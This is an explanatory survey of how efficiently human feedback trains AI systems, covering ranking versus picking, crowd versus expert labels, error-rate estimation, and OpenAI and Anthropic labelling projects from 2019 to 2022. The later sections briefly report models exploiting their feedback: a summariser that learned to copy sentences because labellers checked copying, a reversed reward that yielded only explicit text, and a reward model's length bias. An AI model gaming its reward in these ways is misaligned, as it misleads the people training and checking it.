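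In their abstract, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues claim that choosing questions by information rate cuts learning time by more than 57% compared with well-chosen labels. They don't show this calculation, but they describe the steps leading to it. They first estimated how much more information each format provides than a single label. These ratios stayed roughly constant during learning, so they needed to be calculated only a few times. The researchers then divided the ratios by the answer times from the two formulas. The information rate for picking was highest with three words, while the rate for ranking kept rising up to ten words, the largest set they considered. They therefore simulated a learner that asked for rankings of ten words and plotted its error against the estimated time.

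Larger rankings can give more information per second because the time grows in proportion to the number of words, while the maximum information grows faster. Ranking four words gives up to 6.9 bits in 17.3 seconds, or 0.40 bits per second, and ranking ten words gives up to 25.3 bits in 43.8 seconds, or 0.58 bits per second. If the 57% refers to the same 75% accuracy, the learner must have reached it with about 56 rankings of ten words, in 41 minutes. But the timing study stopped at eight words, and people may not order ten words as reliably as four.

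The estimated information rates also don't fully match the accuracy results. The researchers estimated a higher rate for ranking than for picking at every set size, but at four words picking has slightly better totals in the table. Their choice of format also depends on the interface. When they assumed different answer times, the best question became a pick from two words. Picking from ten words instead of three reduced the error faster per question but more slowly per second. Christiano and colleagues had faced a similar trade-off when they chose the length of their clips.

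The researchers repeated the simulations with more than 20,000 landscape photographs, which the system had to classify as attractive or not. With labels alone, the system did not reach 65% accuracy within 2,000 questions, while with either picking or ranking it did so in fewer than 1,000. The researchers did not time anyone on photographs.

### Why six comparisons are not six independent answers

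Developers of language models often ask people to rank several answers and then split the ranking into pairwise comparisons, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. A ranking of K items gives one comparison for each pair, or K(K−1)/2 in total, so four items give six comparisons and ten give 45.

The ranking carries less information than these numbers suggest. K items have K! possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most log2(K!) bits, or about 4.6 bits for four items. The six comparisons among four items could carry six bits if they were independent, but 40 of the 64 possible combinations of answers are contradictory. If a labeller puts A above B and B above C, for example, A must also be above C, so that comparison adds nothing. The gap widens as the set grows, and a ranking of ten items provides 45 comparisons but at most 21.8 bits.

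The Plackett-Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of picks, leads to the same limit. Picking the best of four items provides up to two bits, picking the best of the remaining three up to 1.6, and picking the better of the last two up to one. The position of the final item is then fixed, so it adds no information. One mistake can also affect several comparisons. Someone who accidentally puts the best of four answers last gets three of the six pairwise comparisons wrong.

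Counting comparisons can therefore make rankings look far more efficient than they are. According to the timing formulas, picking from two words takes 5.3 seconds and gives one comparison, while ranking four words takes 17.3 seconds and gives six, or one every 2.9 seconds. By that count, ranking is almost twice as fast. The difference nearly disappears when the information is measured in bits and includes the positive and negative labels that both formats collect. Picking then gives at most one bit every 2.6 seconds, and ranking at most one every 2.5 seconds.

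### Comparisons against scores

Studies that timed people both comparing two things and scoring one have had mixed results on which is quicker, though researchers often assume that comparing is. All of the following numbers come from very small groups.

Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, asked seven people to judge paintings and kept the five whose answers varied enough to suggest they were paying attention. Each person scored ten paintings from 1 to 10 for beauty and for how much they liked them, and compared ten pairs. A comparison took 10.7 seconds on average and a rating 27.3, so comparing took about 60% less time. The difference was 74% for recognisable scenes and 45% for abstract paintings.

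A faster answer is not necessarily more efficient, because it may carry less information. A score on a ten-point scale can carry up to 3.3 bits, so scoring a painting could provide one bit every 8.2 seconds, which is less time than a comparison takes. People rarely use a scale consistently enough to reach that limit, but the time saved by comparisons still depends on how many are needed. Bethi and colleagues also trained models on an existing set of paintings that five people had rated. They turned the ratings into comparisons and found that with ten comparisons per painting, a model came within 5 to 10% of the performance of one trained on the ratings, at least for recognisable scenes. They estimated that for 1,000 paintings, collecting five ratings each would take about 38 hours and making ten comparisons each about 30. Comparisons therefore save about 21% of the time at similar performance,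 although each answer takes 60% less time. The saving could be even smaller with real comparisons, because these were derived from the average of five people's ratings, which is less noisy than a single person's answers.

For image captions, comparing was not significantly faster than scoring. Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, timed eight people on three tasks, with ten questions for each. Scoring how well a caption fitted its image took 10.2 seconds on average. Choosing the better of two images with captions took 9.5 seconds, as did choosing the better of two captions for one image. Only five of the eight people were faster at choosing between two captioned images than at scoring one, and four were faster at choosing between two captions for the same image. Minni and colleagues suggest that a comparison is easier to decide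 but takes about twice as much reading, and reading made up much of the roughly ten seconds per question.

When people compared pairs of captioned images directly, two people gave the same answer for 95% of the pairs, but only 85% when the researchers converted their scores into comparisons. However, the researchers had chosen pairs that differed by an average of 2.6 points on a five-point scale, so most of the answers were obvious. In the study of paintings, people agreed less on comparisons than on scores.

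### When extra detail is cheap

A developer can also ask labellers to add something to a comparison, such as the reason for their choice. This raises the information rate only if

extra bits / extra seconds > bits so far / seconds so far.

Reading time counts as human time. If someone has spent seven minutes on two long answers, another 36 seconds increases the information learned per second if it adds more than about 9% to the total information. After a four-second label, the same 36 seconds would have to add more than nine times as much information as the label provided.

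*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) timed four people as they compared pairs of long answers to deliberately difficult questions about a document. Just choosing the better answer took an average of 419 seconds per pair. When people also highlighted the passages they liked or disliked and ticked boxes to explain why, the average was 455 seconds, only 9% longer. These averages exclude unusually long and short times to reduce the effect of breaks.

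People highlighted about ten passages per pair and ticked nearly four boxes for each, which they could hardly have done in only 36 extra seconds. Highlighting may have replaced some of the rereading and weighing that people otherwise do before they choose, or the two sets of timings may have differed in some other way. Reading took up most of the time in both formats.

The language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and the researchers paired each version with the next to make more training comparisons. One pair of answers could yield about 10.4 comparisons instead of one, which makes the method more than nine times as fast per comparison. But CH-Wang and colleagues warn against simply counting pairs, and their results support this. They rated the trained models on the Elo scale, which is based on how often people preferred one model's answers to another's. A model trained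 on ordinary comparisons scored 1,465, one trained on 277 of the step-by-step comparisons scored 1,620, and one trained on all 1,303 scored 1,634. The highlighted passages seem to have been valuable, but nearly five times as many comparisons from the same annotations added only 14 points.

An earlier paper, *Active Learning for Coreference Resolution using Discrete Annotation* (Li, Stanovsky and Zettlemoyer, 2020), measured more directly how much time people save by not having to reread a text. Labellers identified which phrases in a text refer to the same thing. In a sentence about a volcano known to locals as Po-po, for example, the software might ask whether "Po-po" and "locals" refer to the same thing. If they said no, it asked them to mark the first phrase that did refer to Po-po. Seven people with a background in language technology averaged 16.0 seconds on the yes-or-no question and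 15.6 on the follow-up. One person who answered only follow-up questions averaged 28.0 seconds, so having already thought about the phrase seems to have saved about 12 seconds.

The follow-up question also provides much more information, because the labeller chooses from many phrases instead of answering yes or no. Li and colleagues estimate that labelling an average document completely would take 15,050 yes-or-no questions but at most 201 follow-ups. At the measured speeds, the yes-or-no questions would take about 67 hours, while the follow-ups would take less than two, even counting a yes-or-no question before each one.

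Explanations take far longer when people give them separately after a quick judgement. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional annotators at Amazon compared chatbot answers in short conversations. They made 2,100 judgements of which answer was more helpful, averaging 57 seconds each, and 2,100 of which was less harmful, averaging 56 seconds. They later watched a replay of their work and explained their reasoning aloud, which took another 275 seconds for helpfulness and 309 for harmlessness, or about five times as long as the judgements. These explanations also added about eight times as many seconds as highlighting passages did, so reading time alone can't account for the contrast. People could highlight passages while reading, whereas these annotators had to go back over a finished decision and talk through it.

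He and colleagues used the explanations to help a language model predict each annotator's later choices among "A", "B" and "neutral". Adding explanations to examples that otherwise contained only judgements raised average accuracy from 50.1% to 53.7% for helpfulness and from 48.9% to 50.5% for harmlessness. In the time it took to make and explain one judgement, an annotator could have made about six without explanations. Using more examples also improved accuracy, but averaged over all the formats, it hardly changed between four examples and eight. The software recorded mouse movements and clicks without taking any of the annotators' time, but including them usually made the predictions worse.

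Explanations may therefore be worth the time they take once further judgements have stopped helping, and a developer may not need many of them. The prompts contained at most eight examples, and an annotator could make and explain eight judgements in about 45 to 50 minutes. Judging and explaining a full set of 100 pairs took more than nine hours.

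## How many non-expert votes equal one expert

A developer can put the same question to several cheap labellers and combine their answers, in the hope that their mistakes cancel out. Whether this saves anything depends on how many labellers it takes to match one expert.

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tried to find out how many non-expert labels equal one expert label. They used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. They chose five language tasks that already had expert labels and that they thought people without linguistics training could easily learn. Ten workers labelled each item.

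| Task | Items | Labels | Total pay | Ten non-experts combined | Expert benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a headline for six emotions and overall tone | 100 | 7,000 | $2.00 | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for one expert |
| Rate how similar two words are | 30 | 300 | $0.20 | Correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | 0.958 for ten people in an earlier study |
| Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 800 | 8,000 | $8.00 | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91% to 96% |
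| Decide which of two events came first | 462 | 4,620 | $13.86 | 94% correct | None for this version |
| Choose the meaning of "president" in a text | 177 | 1,770 | $1.76 | 99.4% correct | None |

Only the headline task directly shows how many non-experts equal one expert. On average, the mean rating of four non-experts agreed with the other experts as well as one expert's rating did. The number depended on what was being rated. Two non-experts were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, but overall tone required five, joy seven and surprise nine. Ten were not quite enough for fear.

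Ten votes also fell short of the experts at judging whether one sentence follows from another, although the crowd's accuracy and the experts' agreement with each other are not quite the same measure. On the meaning of "president", the crowd disagreed with the expert label only once, by nine votes to one, and the expert label was wrong because it identified the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

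All 21,690 labels cost $25.82, or 840 labels per dollar. Snow and colleagues report how long they waited for the answers, but not how long people spent labeling. If someone took ten seconds to read two sentences and decide whether one followed from the other, they earned about 36 cents an hour. Ten votes on one pair of sentences cost a cent at that rate, but would cost about 20 cents at a minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

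The savings therefore came from very low pay, while voting increases the total human time. If everyone works at the same speed, four non-experts together spend four times as long on a headline as one expert does. Replacing the expert then saves money only if the expert's hourly pay is more than four times a non-expert's.

Snow and colleagues also used the headline labels to train a simple program to predict the emotions in 900 other headlines. For five of the seven ratings, the program did better when trained on one non-expert label per headline than on one expert's labels. They suggest that an expert's personal bias affects every headline the expert labels, whereas the non-expert labels come from several people with different biases. The program was poor at the task either way. Its predictions had an average correlation with the experts' ratings of 0.12 after training on one expert's labels,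 0.14 with one non-expert label per headline, and 0.19 with ten.

### When a majority is more accurate than its members

Suppose three labellers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the general formula for 2N + 1 labellers who are each right with probability p:

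P(majority is right) = sum over i from 0 to N of C(2N+1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1−p)^i.

Here i is the number of labellers who are wrong, and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose them. The first four rows of this table use the formula.

| Accuracy of one labeller | 3 votes | 5 votes | 7 votes | 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 97% | 98% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 87% | 90% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 71% | 73% |
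| 45% | 43% | 41% | 39% | 38% |
| 70%, with shared mistakes | 77% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

If non-experts are each right 70% of the time, it takes a majority vote of nine to match an expert who is right 90% of the time. At 60% accuracy, nine votes fall well short of that. Below 50%, each extra pair of votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

The last row assumes that all the labellers get the same 20% of the items wrong and are right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each labeller is still right 70% of the time, but adding votes cannot raise the accuracy above 80%. A developer who knew only the 70% figure could not tell this crowd from the one in the second row. Shared mistakes are most likely on questions where non-experts cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

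A majority can also do worse than its best member. If three labellers are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, so using the best labeller alone would be more accurate and need only a third of the labels. If their accuracies are 65%, 70% and 75%, the majority is right 78.5% of the time, which is better than any of them alone.

### Repeating old items or labelling new ones

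Every repeated label could have gone to a new item instead. If both answers are equally likely, nine labels that are each right 70% of the time carry about 1.07 bits in total when they go to nine different items. If they all go to one item and the developer keeps only the majority answer, they carry 0.53 bits. Repetition may still be worthwhile, because the model being trained may not be able to use all the information in noisy labels.

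Sheng and colleagues tested this on 12 existing datasets, using a program instead of human labelers. The program gave the correct label with a fixed probability and the opposite label otherwise. The researchers then used these labels to train decision trees, which classify items through a series of simple tests.

On a dataset of mushrooms, repeating labels for the same 100 examples worked better than labelling new ones when each label was right 60% of the time. Labelling new examples worked better when each label was right 80% of the time and the starting set had only 50 examples. After a few repeats, nearly all the labels for those 50 mushrooms were correct, so the model could improve further only by seeing more mushrooms. In general, repeating labels is the better choice when labels are very noisy and the model already has enough examples that a few more would add little.

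Sheng and colleagues cite a survey of five experts in which no two agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses, so an accuracy of 60% may be realistic.

The more an item costs compared with a label, the stronger the case for labelling each item several times. Suppose obtaining an item, such as a medical scan, costs three times as much as labelling it. An item with one label then costs four units and an item with five labels costs eight, so the same budget buys half as many items with five labels each. If each label is 60% accurate, a majority of five is right 68% of the time. In the experiments with these costs and this accuracy, five labels per item beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other.

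In RLHF, new items are usually plentiful because the agent produces clips or answers as it trains. A repeated label also takes as much human time as a new one, because the second labeller has to watch or read the whole item. Both are reasons to label new comparisons rather than relabel old ones. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula also allows for some wrong answers, so noisy labels may harm it less than they harm a decision tree.

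Majority votes can even distort a reward model's scores. If 73% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula puts the gap between their scores at 1. A majority of nine people would choose A about 93% of the time, so a reward model trained only on majority answers would learn a gap of about 2.7. The developer should keep the minority votes because they show how close the two answers are. Sheng and colleagues kept minority labels in a similar way, by training the model on a copy of each item for every label the item had received, with each copy weighted by the votes for its label. This worked better than majority voting when labels were right 60% of the time, but made no difference at 80%.

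A developer can also collect repeat labels only for items that are in doubt. Sheng and colleagues found that relabeling the items with split votes did worse in the long run than giving every item the same number of labels. Under this rule, the developer never relabels an item that got three identical wrong answers, and keeps relabeling items whose votes will always be split. When labelers are 60% accurate, a vote of 600 to 400 leaves almost no doubt about the answer, even though the votes are still split.

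Their best method combined estimates of how likely the current majority was to be wrong, given the vote count on each side, and how unsure the trained model was about the item. When each label was 60% likely to be correct, the model's accuracy averaged 79.5% over the 12 datasets with this method, compared with 73.7% when labels were spread evenly.

Even a simple stopping rule can save votes. Suppose labellers are right 70% of the time, and the software stops asking once one answer leads by three votes. The leading answer is then right 93% of the time after an average of 6.4 votes, whereas the majority of a fixed panel of nine is right 90% of the time. This again assumes that labellers make mistakes independently.

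### Finding the reliable labellers without an answer key

Majority voting gives a careful labeller and a careless one the same influence. If each labeller is right with a known probability p, whatever the correct answer, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a vote is

weight = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one 90% labeller outweighs five 60% labellers. Someone who guesses gets a weight of zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

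Snow and colleagues used a more detailed version of this rule, which allows for workers who recognise one answer better than the other. In each test, they estimated each worker's error rates from expert labels for 95% of the items. Compared with plain voting, weighting raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 3.4 points for judging the order of events. However, a developer who hires non-experts to save experts' time would have far fewer expert labels for estimating error rates.

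Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had already found a way to estimate error rates with no answer key at all. They developed it for patient records, in which the people who record a patient's condition make mistakes and the true answer may be unavailable. The method gives each labeller an error table, which lists how often that person gives each possible answer to items of each true category. It then works as follows:

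1. Make a first guess at the right answer for each item, for example from the share of votes for each category.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and use them to fill in every labeller's error table. Also estimate how common each category is.
3. For each item and each possible category, multiply the frequency of the category by the probability that each labeller would have given the answer they gave. Scale the results so that they add up to 1. They are the new probabilities for the item's true category.
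4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers barely change.

This is possible because careful labellers tend to agree with each other, while someone who guesses agrees with the rest only by chance. The guesser has less influence after the first round, so the estimated answers become more accurate. Those answers then give better estimates of everyone's reliability.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the third step overturns a majority. Category 1 makes up 20% of items and category 2 makes up 80%. Two labellers choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2. The first two give the answer "1" to 75% and 65% of the items that really belong to category 1, but also to 40% and 30% of those in category 2. The third answers "2" for only 10% of category 1 items and for 80% of category 2 items. The calculation is

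category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768.

After scaling, category 2 has a probability of 89%, although it lost the vote two to one. This is partly because category 2 is more common, but its probability would still be 66% if both categories were equally common.

Error tables also distinguish bias from carelessness. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, applied the method to five dentists' judgments of tooth decay from X-rays. By its estimates, one dentist found 91% of decayed teeth but also called 31% of healthy ones decayed. The other four rarely misjudged a healthy tooth but missed 29% to 59% of decayed ones. A single accuracy figure would hide this difference and would depend mostly on how many of the teeth were healthy. These experts differed so much that the number of non-expert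 votes needed to equal one expert would depend on which expert was chosen.

With little data, the method can be overconfident. Pullin and colleagues also used Dawid and Skene's original data, in which five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. When they fitted only the most probable set of error rates, which is close to the original approach, they estimated a 98% chance that one patient belonged to the second category. The estimate was only 62% when they took into account all the error rates consistent with the data. For 40 of the 45 patients, both approaches left almost no doubt about the category.

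A more serious weakness is that the method assumes labellers' mistakes are independent among items of the same true category. If most labellers share a false belief, the method rates them as reliable and marks down the few who are right. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2018) simulated crowds with a growing share of labellers who were usually wrong. Past a certain point, the accuracy of both plain voting and Dawid and Skene's method fell steeply. The paper's own method delays this drop by having experts label a small random sample and rating the crowd against it. This uses a little expert time to check the non-experts, whereas Google later tried replacing as many as 100,000 crowd labels with a few hundred from experts.

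### Several trainers for one agent

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodgríguez (2025) applied these ideas to agents. Their agent already receives a reward from its environment, and the trainers speed up its learning by marking some of its actions as right or wrong. The method builds on an earlier algorithm called Advise. If a trainer is right with probability C, and has marked an action right Δ more times than wrong, the agent multiplies its own probability of choosing that action by

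(C / (1 − C))^Δ

and then rescales the probabilities of all its actions. One "right" from a trainer with a C of 0.8 makes the action four times as likely relative to the others. From a trainer with a C of 0.6, it makes the action only one and a half times as likely. Taking the logarithm of this factor gives the same weight as in the voting formula.

Advise requires C as an input and allows only one trainer. Erskine and colleagues infer C for each of several trainers by alternately estimating the trainers' reliability and the best actions, much as Dawid and Skene do. The agent initially assumes that every trainer is right about 90% of the time. It also uses what it has learned from its own rewards, so it can discover that a trainer is unreliable even if the other trainers agree with that person. After each episode, the agent asks for feedback on the actions it is most unsure about.

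All the trainers were simulated. In the simple games, four programs gave the correct feedback 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. When all four judge the same action, an equal vote with ties broken at random is right only about 74% of the time. With the ideal weights, the vote is right 91% of the time, because the least accurate trainer's answers count in reverse. The best trainer alone would be right 90% of the time with a quarter of the labels.

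The researchers first tested the reliability estimates in a small version of Pac-Man. An agent that always assumed a C of 0.8 learned poorly when the true value was lower, while an agent that estimated C did well at every value from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent that assumed 0.8 did best when that was the true value, so having to estimate C makes learning slightly worse.

The most realistic test was a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chose insulin doses. The five trainers had accuracies from 30% to 90%. The table shows how much of the time blood sugar stayed within the target range during training.

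| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having any feedback, and choosing the questions added five to eight percentage points. In the games, choosing the questions helped in Pac-Man and on maps with few safe routes, but made almost no difference in a taxi game where many routes led to success.

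Erskine and colleagues did not test an agent that gave all trainers equal votes or one that learned from a single expert, so their results do not show how many non-expert votes equal one expert. Their simulated trainers also made independent mistakes at a fixed rate, which favors the method, but real people who dose insulin by the same wrong rule of thumb would make the same mistakes.

Erskine and colleagues also point to *Crowd-PrefRL*, in which Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern combine comparisons from a varied crowd and train agents on the result. That setting is closer to ordinary RLHF because the agent gets no reward from its environment. Without such a reward or some expert labels, the only way to judge a labeller's reliability is to compare their answers with those of other labellers, so someone with unusual but sincere preferences can look the same as someone who makes mistakes.

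## Contractors and crowdworkers as teachers of language models, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic used human comparisons to train language models to write summaries, follow instructions and hold conversations. Judging a summary takes longer than judging a two-second video clip, and careful people often disagree about which summary is better. The companies therefore had to decide how much of their labelling budgets to spend on more labels and how much on training and checking labellers. OpenAI began with many quick labels, disliked the result and shifted towards training and checking its labellers. Anthropic later hoped that a large, lightly checked dataset would be as cost-effective as a smaller, carefully checked one.

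### Sixty thousand labels and a model that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Freelancers working through the data company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs, so they read the original text only once to judge all four. The researchers had first asked for scores from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently from one another, and their standards drifted as the model changed.

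For the two writing styles, 5,000 labels were enough. A majority of three labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Quadrupling the number of labels made almost no difference. In an earlier test with a program in place of the labellers, the researchers had needed 20,000 to 60,000 answers to do nearly as well as training directly on the program's own score. That test used a smaller model and a stricter measure of success, so the comparison doesn't show that people teach better than programs, but the test would have been a poor guide to how many human labels were needed.

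The summarization tasks used up to 60,000 labels per dataset. People labelled while the model trained, and the software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting so that labellers never ran out. To measure agreement, 5% of the questions each went to five people, so the 60,000 labels covered only about 50,000 different questions.

Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. But the model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. It was somewhat selective, skipping greetings and other preamble, but labellers still slightly preferred a simpler method that copied the first three sentences of every text.

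The instructions told labellers to mark down summaries that contained invented information but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the model trained on labellers' judgments and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues also suspected that some labellers were checking whether a summary copied the text, because this is much faster than checking whether it represents the text well.

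Scale AI tried to catch poor labellers by mixing in test questions on which several trusted labellers had agreed. But by the time it identified someone as unreliable, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. The test questions also used text from the original model, so labellers could recognise them more easily as training changed the model's style. The published label counts leave out the test questions and the discarded answers. Ziegler and colleagues warn that for a short training run, this uncounted labelling can easily exceed the labelling used.

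The labellers also had no way to raise an alarm. During one training run, a programming error reversed the reward. Because the instructions told labellers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a run that was going wrong.

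### Labellers paid by the hour

For its next project, OpenAI returned to Reddit posts and collected labels in large batches between rounds of training. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few labellers and then wrote detailed instructions. During paid training, new labellers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

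Labellers were paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which removed one reason to hurry. They read each summary and wrote down what they thought it meant before seeing the Reddit post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once the reader knows the story. They then read the post and said which of two summaries was better and how sure they were. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

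This work produced 64,832 comparisons and took "thousands of labeler hours", as well as much of the researchers' own time. Even 2,000 hours would mean nearly two minutes per comparison, more than 20 times as long as the contractors of 2017 spent on a pair of clips. If labellers earned $15 an hour and a graphics processor cost $2 an hour, 2,000 hours of labelling would cost $30,000, and the 320 processor-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model would cost about $15,400. At these prices, labels would make up two thirds of the combined cost, compared with about 59% for the Atari games.

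Labellers agreed with researchers much more often in 2020 than in 2019. In 2019, two researchers who picked the best of four Reddit summaries made the same choice 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 38% of the time (the 2019 paper's main text gives 46%). In 2020, on the comparisons that researchers had checked most, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labellers 77%.

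The chance of agreeing by luck is 25% with four options and 50% with two, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, gives a fairer comparison. Kappa between researchers barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. Between researchers and labellers it rose from 0.17 to 0.54, or from 0.28 if the main text of the earlier paper is right. The labellers had come to judge summaries much as the researchers did. However, the 2020 figure of 0.54 covers a favourable subset. Across the whole training set, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time, a kappa of 0.46.

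The summaries improved too. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on the comparisons, beat the summaries written by the posts' authors 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, did so 43% of the time. Summaries that only copied sentences from the Reddit posts did poorly with these labellers.

On news articles, however, even the carefully trained labellers preferred the first three sentences to the official summary. Stiennon and colleagues reviewed 143 of these judgements and found them mostly reasonable. In the 20 cases where the labeller strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 of the official summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. Some of what looked like careless labelling in 2019 was therefore probably a fair judgement of poor official summaries.

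Better labelling can't account for all of the improvement. The new models were up to nine times larger and were trained on human-written summaries before the comparisons began. The researchers had also changed the reinforcement learning algorithm. Still, the number of labels had hardly grown, and a choice between two summaries can convey only half as much information as a choice among four.

### What more labels were worth

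Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting labellers' choices by about 1.1%, so eight times as much labelling raised it by a little over 3%. At the same rate, another 1.1% would require 64,000 more comparisons, or thousands more hours of labelling. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8% and took no human time.

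By then, the larger reward model was approaching the accuracy of a single person. In a separate test, labellers made small edits that improved summaries. The model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a second group of people preferred it 84% of the time. But the model was biased towards longer summaries. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

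Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison and spent the time they saved on new pairs. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but it tripled the labelling time. A rough calculation, which assumes that every pair has a correct answer and that researchers miss it independently, shows why the gain was so small. Two researchers will agree 73% of the time if each is right 84% of the time, and even a labeller who was always right would then match a researcher on only 84% of pairs. A labeller who matches researchers 72% of the time must be right about 82% of the time, and a majority of three such labellers would match them 78% of the time, close to the 77% observed. Most of the remaining disagreement would then come from the researchers' errors.

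The researchers also tried removing the worst data, but this didn't help. Labels that people gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but the reward model was still more accurate with them than without them. Leaving out workers who often disagreed with the researchers didn't improve it either. These results are some of the best evidence against strict filtering after labels are collected, and they come from the strictest labelling project of the period. Choosing, training and correcting labellers beforehand may still have been worthwhile, because it affects every label they give afterwards.

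### Forty contractors for InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to almost any customer request. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing website Upwork. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers, and write replies to delicate requests. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for at least 75% agreement on each, but applied this cutoff loosely. Because the researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, they also asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

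These labellers were not experts on most of the subjects they read about, but 17 of the 19 who answered a survey had a university degree. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. The researchers told labellers to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked, and kept the team small so that they could stay in close contact with people who did the work full time.

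For each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers. The rankings yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. When the researchers shuffled these overlapping pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass: it memorised the training examples and predicted new choices less well. Keeping all the pairs from one ranking together solved the problem.

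Labellers on the team agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, nearly the same rate as researchers comparing summaries two years earlier. OpenAI also hired a separate group who took no screening test and supplied no training data. This group agreed with each other more often, at 77.3%, and preferred InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 about as often as the team did. The screening test therefore did not produce an unusually consistent group. Its main purpose was to find people who would notice offensive or harmful text, and overall agreement may not measure that ability.

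Ouyang and colleagues also tested how far the reward model had learned the preferences of particular people. They divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of people in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of people in the group left out with 69.6%, so most of what they had learned carried over to other contractors. Since OpenAI had recruited all the labellers for the same project and given them the same instructions, the result is weak evidence of how well a reward model would predict the preferences of the wider public.

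Training with human feedback took much less computing than the original training of the model. GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, each equal to a day of work at a million billion operations per second. Teaching the largest model from human-written examples took another 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, together adding less than 2%. Labellers preferred the result to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. These figures exclude wages, but they explain why a developer that had already paid for a large model would be willing to pay for labels too.

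### Anthropic's lightly filtered crowd

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with a language model about any task they liked. At each turn, the worker saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a second version of the task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a return comparable to that of a smaller, more intensively checked and filtered dataset.

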